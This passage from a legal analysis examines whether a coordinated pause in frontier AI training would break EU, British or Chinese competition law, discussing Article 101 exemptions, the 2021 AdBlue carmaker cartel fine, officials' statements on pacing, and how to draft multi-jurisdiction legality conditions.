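If a lab doesn't train a model, the model is unavailable in every country, so a pause that is lawful in America can still break European law. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the European Court of Justice held that European competition law covered producers outside the European Community who carried out a price agreement by selling there. The case involved American exporters whose association was exempt from US antitrust law. The exemption made no difference, because the statute allowed the exporters to form a cartel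 but didn't require them to. Labs that paused under an American mandate would have a better argument than labs that paused under an exemption.

If a conditional letter's only condition is an Act of Congress, an American court can see that condition as removing the illegality, but to a European official the Act is just the event that starts the restraint. The labs would have signed an agreement to limit development in Europe, with a starting date that depends on Congress.

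### Article 101 and self-assessment

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a pause rather closely. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone carried it out. The Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, so a lab with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $4 billion.

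Article 101(3) excuses an agreement that meets four conditions. A pause would have to meet all of them:

- It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The labs would say that a safer model is progress. But Felstead quotes an EU regulation on joint research, according to which consumers benefit from an "increased volume and effectiveness of research and development", and a pause cuts the volume.
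- Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The labs have a better case here than in America, because European law doesn't rule out safety in advance as *Professional Engineers* does, and the customers who would lose a better model are among the people the pause protects.
- The restriction must be indispensable. The labs would have to show that shared testing, or separate checkpoints, wouldn't do.
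- The agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. This may be the hardest condition, since a pause works only if nearly every leading lab joins, though the labs could go on competing over their existing models.

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an individual exemption. Now they have to judge for themselves whether the agreement meets the four conditions for exemption, and prove it if someone challenges them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe therefore has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants from the US government. She adds that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

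There are two partial exceptions. Regulation 1/2003, which ended individual exemptions, lets the Commission declare on its own initiative, in the public interest, that Article 101 doesn't apply to an agreement. The Commission appears never to have used this power. It can also give informal guidance. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers that wanted to cooperate to prevent hospital shortages. Comfort letters don't bind the courts, and this one concerned cooperation to increase production.

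An EU member state can't shield a pause agreement from EU competition law the way California might shield one from federal antitrust law. In a 2003 case about a consortium of Italian match manufacturers that divided up production quotas under national legislation, the European Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must set aside a law that requires or encourages companies to break the EU treaty's competition rules. Companies have a defence only for the period when the national law left them no choice.

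### The European carmakers' decision of 2021

In the closest European precedent, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million on 8 July 2021 for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid no fine. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies had agreed on the sizes of the fluid tanks and how far a car should go between refills. This assured each of them that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It was the first time the Commission had treated a restriction of technical development alone, without price fixing, as a cartel.

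The labs could argue that, unlike the American carmakers sued in 1969, they would be holding back a hazard rather than a remedy. In Europe they would have to make that argument under Article 101(3), because the treaty's prohibition covers both kinds of agreement.

The Commission also told the carmakers which of their discussions were acceptable. They could standardise the filler neck through which drivers add the fluid, discuss the fluid's quality, and jointly develop dosing software. The labs could reasonably treat common test methods as acceptable too. Huijts (2026), in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, similarly accepts carefully structured talks on common safety standards as long as they don't keep new companies out or stop them from growing.

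### What European officials have said about pacing

In September 2026 senior members of the European Commission gave the labs different impressions. Infobae's *Ribera defiende una regulación europea de la IA* (2026) reports that on 14 September Teresa Ribera, who is responsible for competition, said AI governance should rest on competitive markets and prevent the concentration of power. The next day Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, said she didn't think an agreement to slow development was very realistic, because someone would always want to speed it up. Levante-EMV's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that she preferred an international agreement on safety rules.

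On 16 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that she would invite the leading labs to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). She based her case largely on hacking and on models that help to improve themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

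That is warmer than anything the White House has said, but the invitation doesn't exempt the labs from competition law. They would be foolish to agree on a slowdown at the meeting, even with the president of the Commission in the room. The officials who would investigate a pause answer to Ribera, who argued in New York on 17 September that competition reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

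The labs could use von der Leyen's meeting to ask for a change in the law. The European Commission (2026) is already revising Regulation 1/2003 and preparing a legislative proposal, and the proposal could restore a form of individual approval for agreements about catastrophic risk. A mandatory pause would take longer. According to Huijts, the EU's AI Act makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them and reduce their risks, but it generally doesn't cover internal research models, so it gives nobody a clear power to order a halt to training. There is little sign that the labs had asked before September. When questioned about Anthropic's proposal, a Commission spokesman knew of no contact with the company, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

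### Britain and China

British competition law has much the same prohibition as Article 101 and the same four-part exception, but the Competition Act 1998 also lets a minister exclude an agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The government did so in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic, and it backdated the order to the start of the month. A minister who was convinced of the danger could protect a pause within weeks, though the order would stop only British enforcement and British lawsuits. Neither the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator, nor its Chinese counterpart appears to have taken a public position on pacing.

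China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology and products. It also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. It allows exemptions for purposes including the public interest, but companies must prove they qualify. The law expressly lets the regulator fine a company up to 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for an agreement that nobody has carried out, so a lab that signed a conditional letter couldn't argue that the law applies only once somebody acts on the agreement.

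This risk is small for American labs, since they sell little in China, but it becomes serious if a Chinese lab signs, as a worldwide pause would eventually require. A Chinese lab that signs would also need legal protection in America. In a lawsuit over vitamin C, American buyers accused Chinese exporters of fixing prices and limiting supply, and the exporters answered that their government had required it. A jury found for the buyers, who were awarded about $147 million after the damages were tripled. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges don't have to treat a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive. The exporters won in 2021, when an appeals court found that Chinese law had required their conduct, a much stronger defence than government permission would have been.

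### Naming several jurisdictions in one condition

A letter that covers more than one country needs a separate test for each, because governments protect agreements in different ways. The legality paragraph of the specimen clause could be rewritten as follows:

2. Legality. All of these are in force: (a) an Act of Congress that protects the scheduled pause from federal, state and private antitrust claims; (b) a decision or regulation of the European Union under which Article 101 does not prohibit the scheduled pause; (c) an order excluding the scheduled pause from the prohibition in the United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998.

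Each condition added to the letter makes the pause legally safer but less likely to happen. Suppose each government has an even chance of acting before the long-stop date and decides independently. The letter then has a one-in-two chance of taking effect with only the American condition, one in four with the EU added, and one in eight with Britain added as well. Governments influence each other, so the real odds would fall less steeply. The last government to act would still decide when the pause began, and it could ask for something in return.

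| Addition | What would meet the condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A US state, instead of Congress | A statute and an official's reasoned approval | Other states can still sue, and Congress can override the approval |
| European Union | A Commission decision or a new regulation | No working procedure; probably years if it needs legislation |
| United Kingdom | A minister's exclusion order | Little delay, but one more government to persuade |
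| China | An exemption or order that covers the pause | Needed mainly if Chinese labs join; Washington may object to the negotiations |

The labs could make the condition easier to meet by requiring less from some governments. For the EU, they might accept an independent lawyer's written opinion that the pause meets Article 101(3), backed by a guidance letter from the Commission. European companies have normally proceeded this way since 2004, but a court or a national authority could still disagree, and the fine could be very large. Labs that insist on certainty may wait indefinitely for a decision that the Commission does not usually issue.

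The labs shouldn't try to solve the problem by leaving Europe out. A clause saying that the pause "does not apply in the European Union" would mean little if the labs stopped training everywhere, because European customers would still go without the new model. Such a clause might work for a pause on deployment, since a lab can release a model in one country and withhold it in another. But then anyone who could reach the European version could use the model that the other governments had agreed to keep back.
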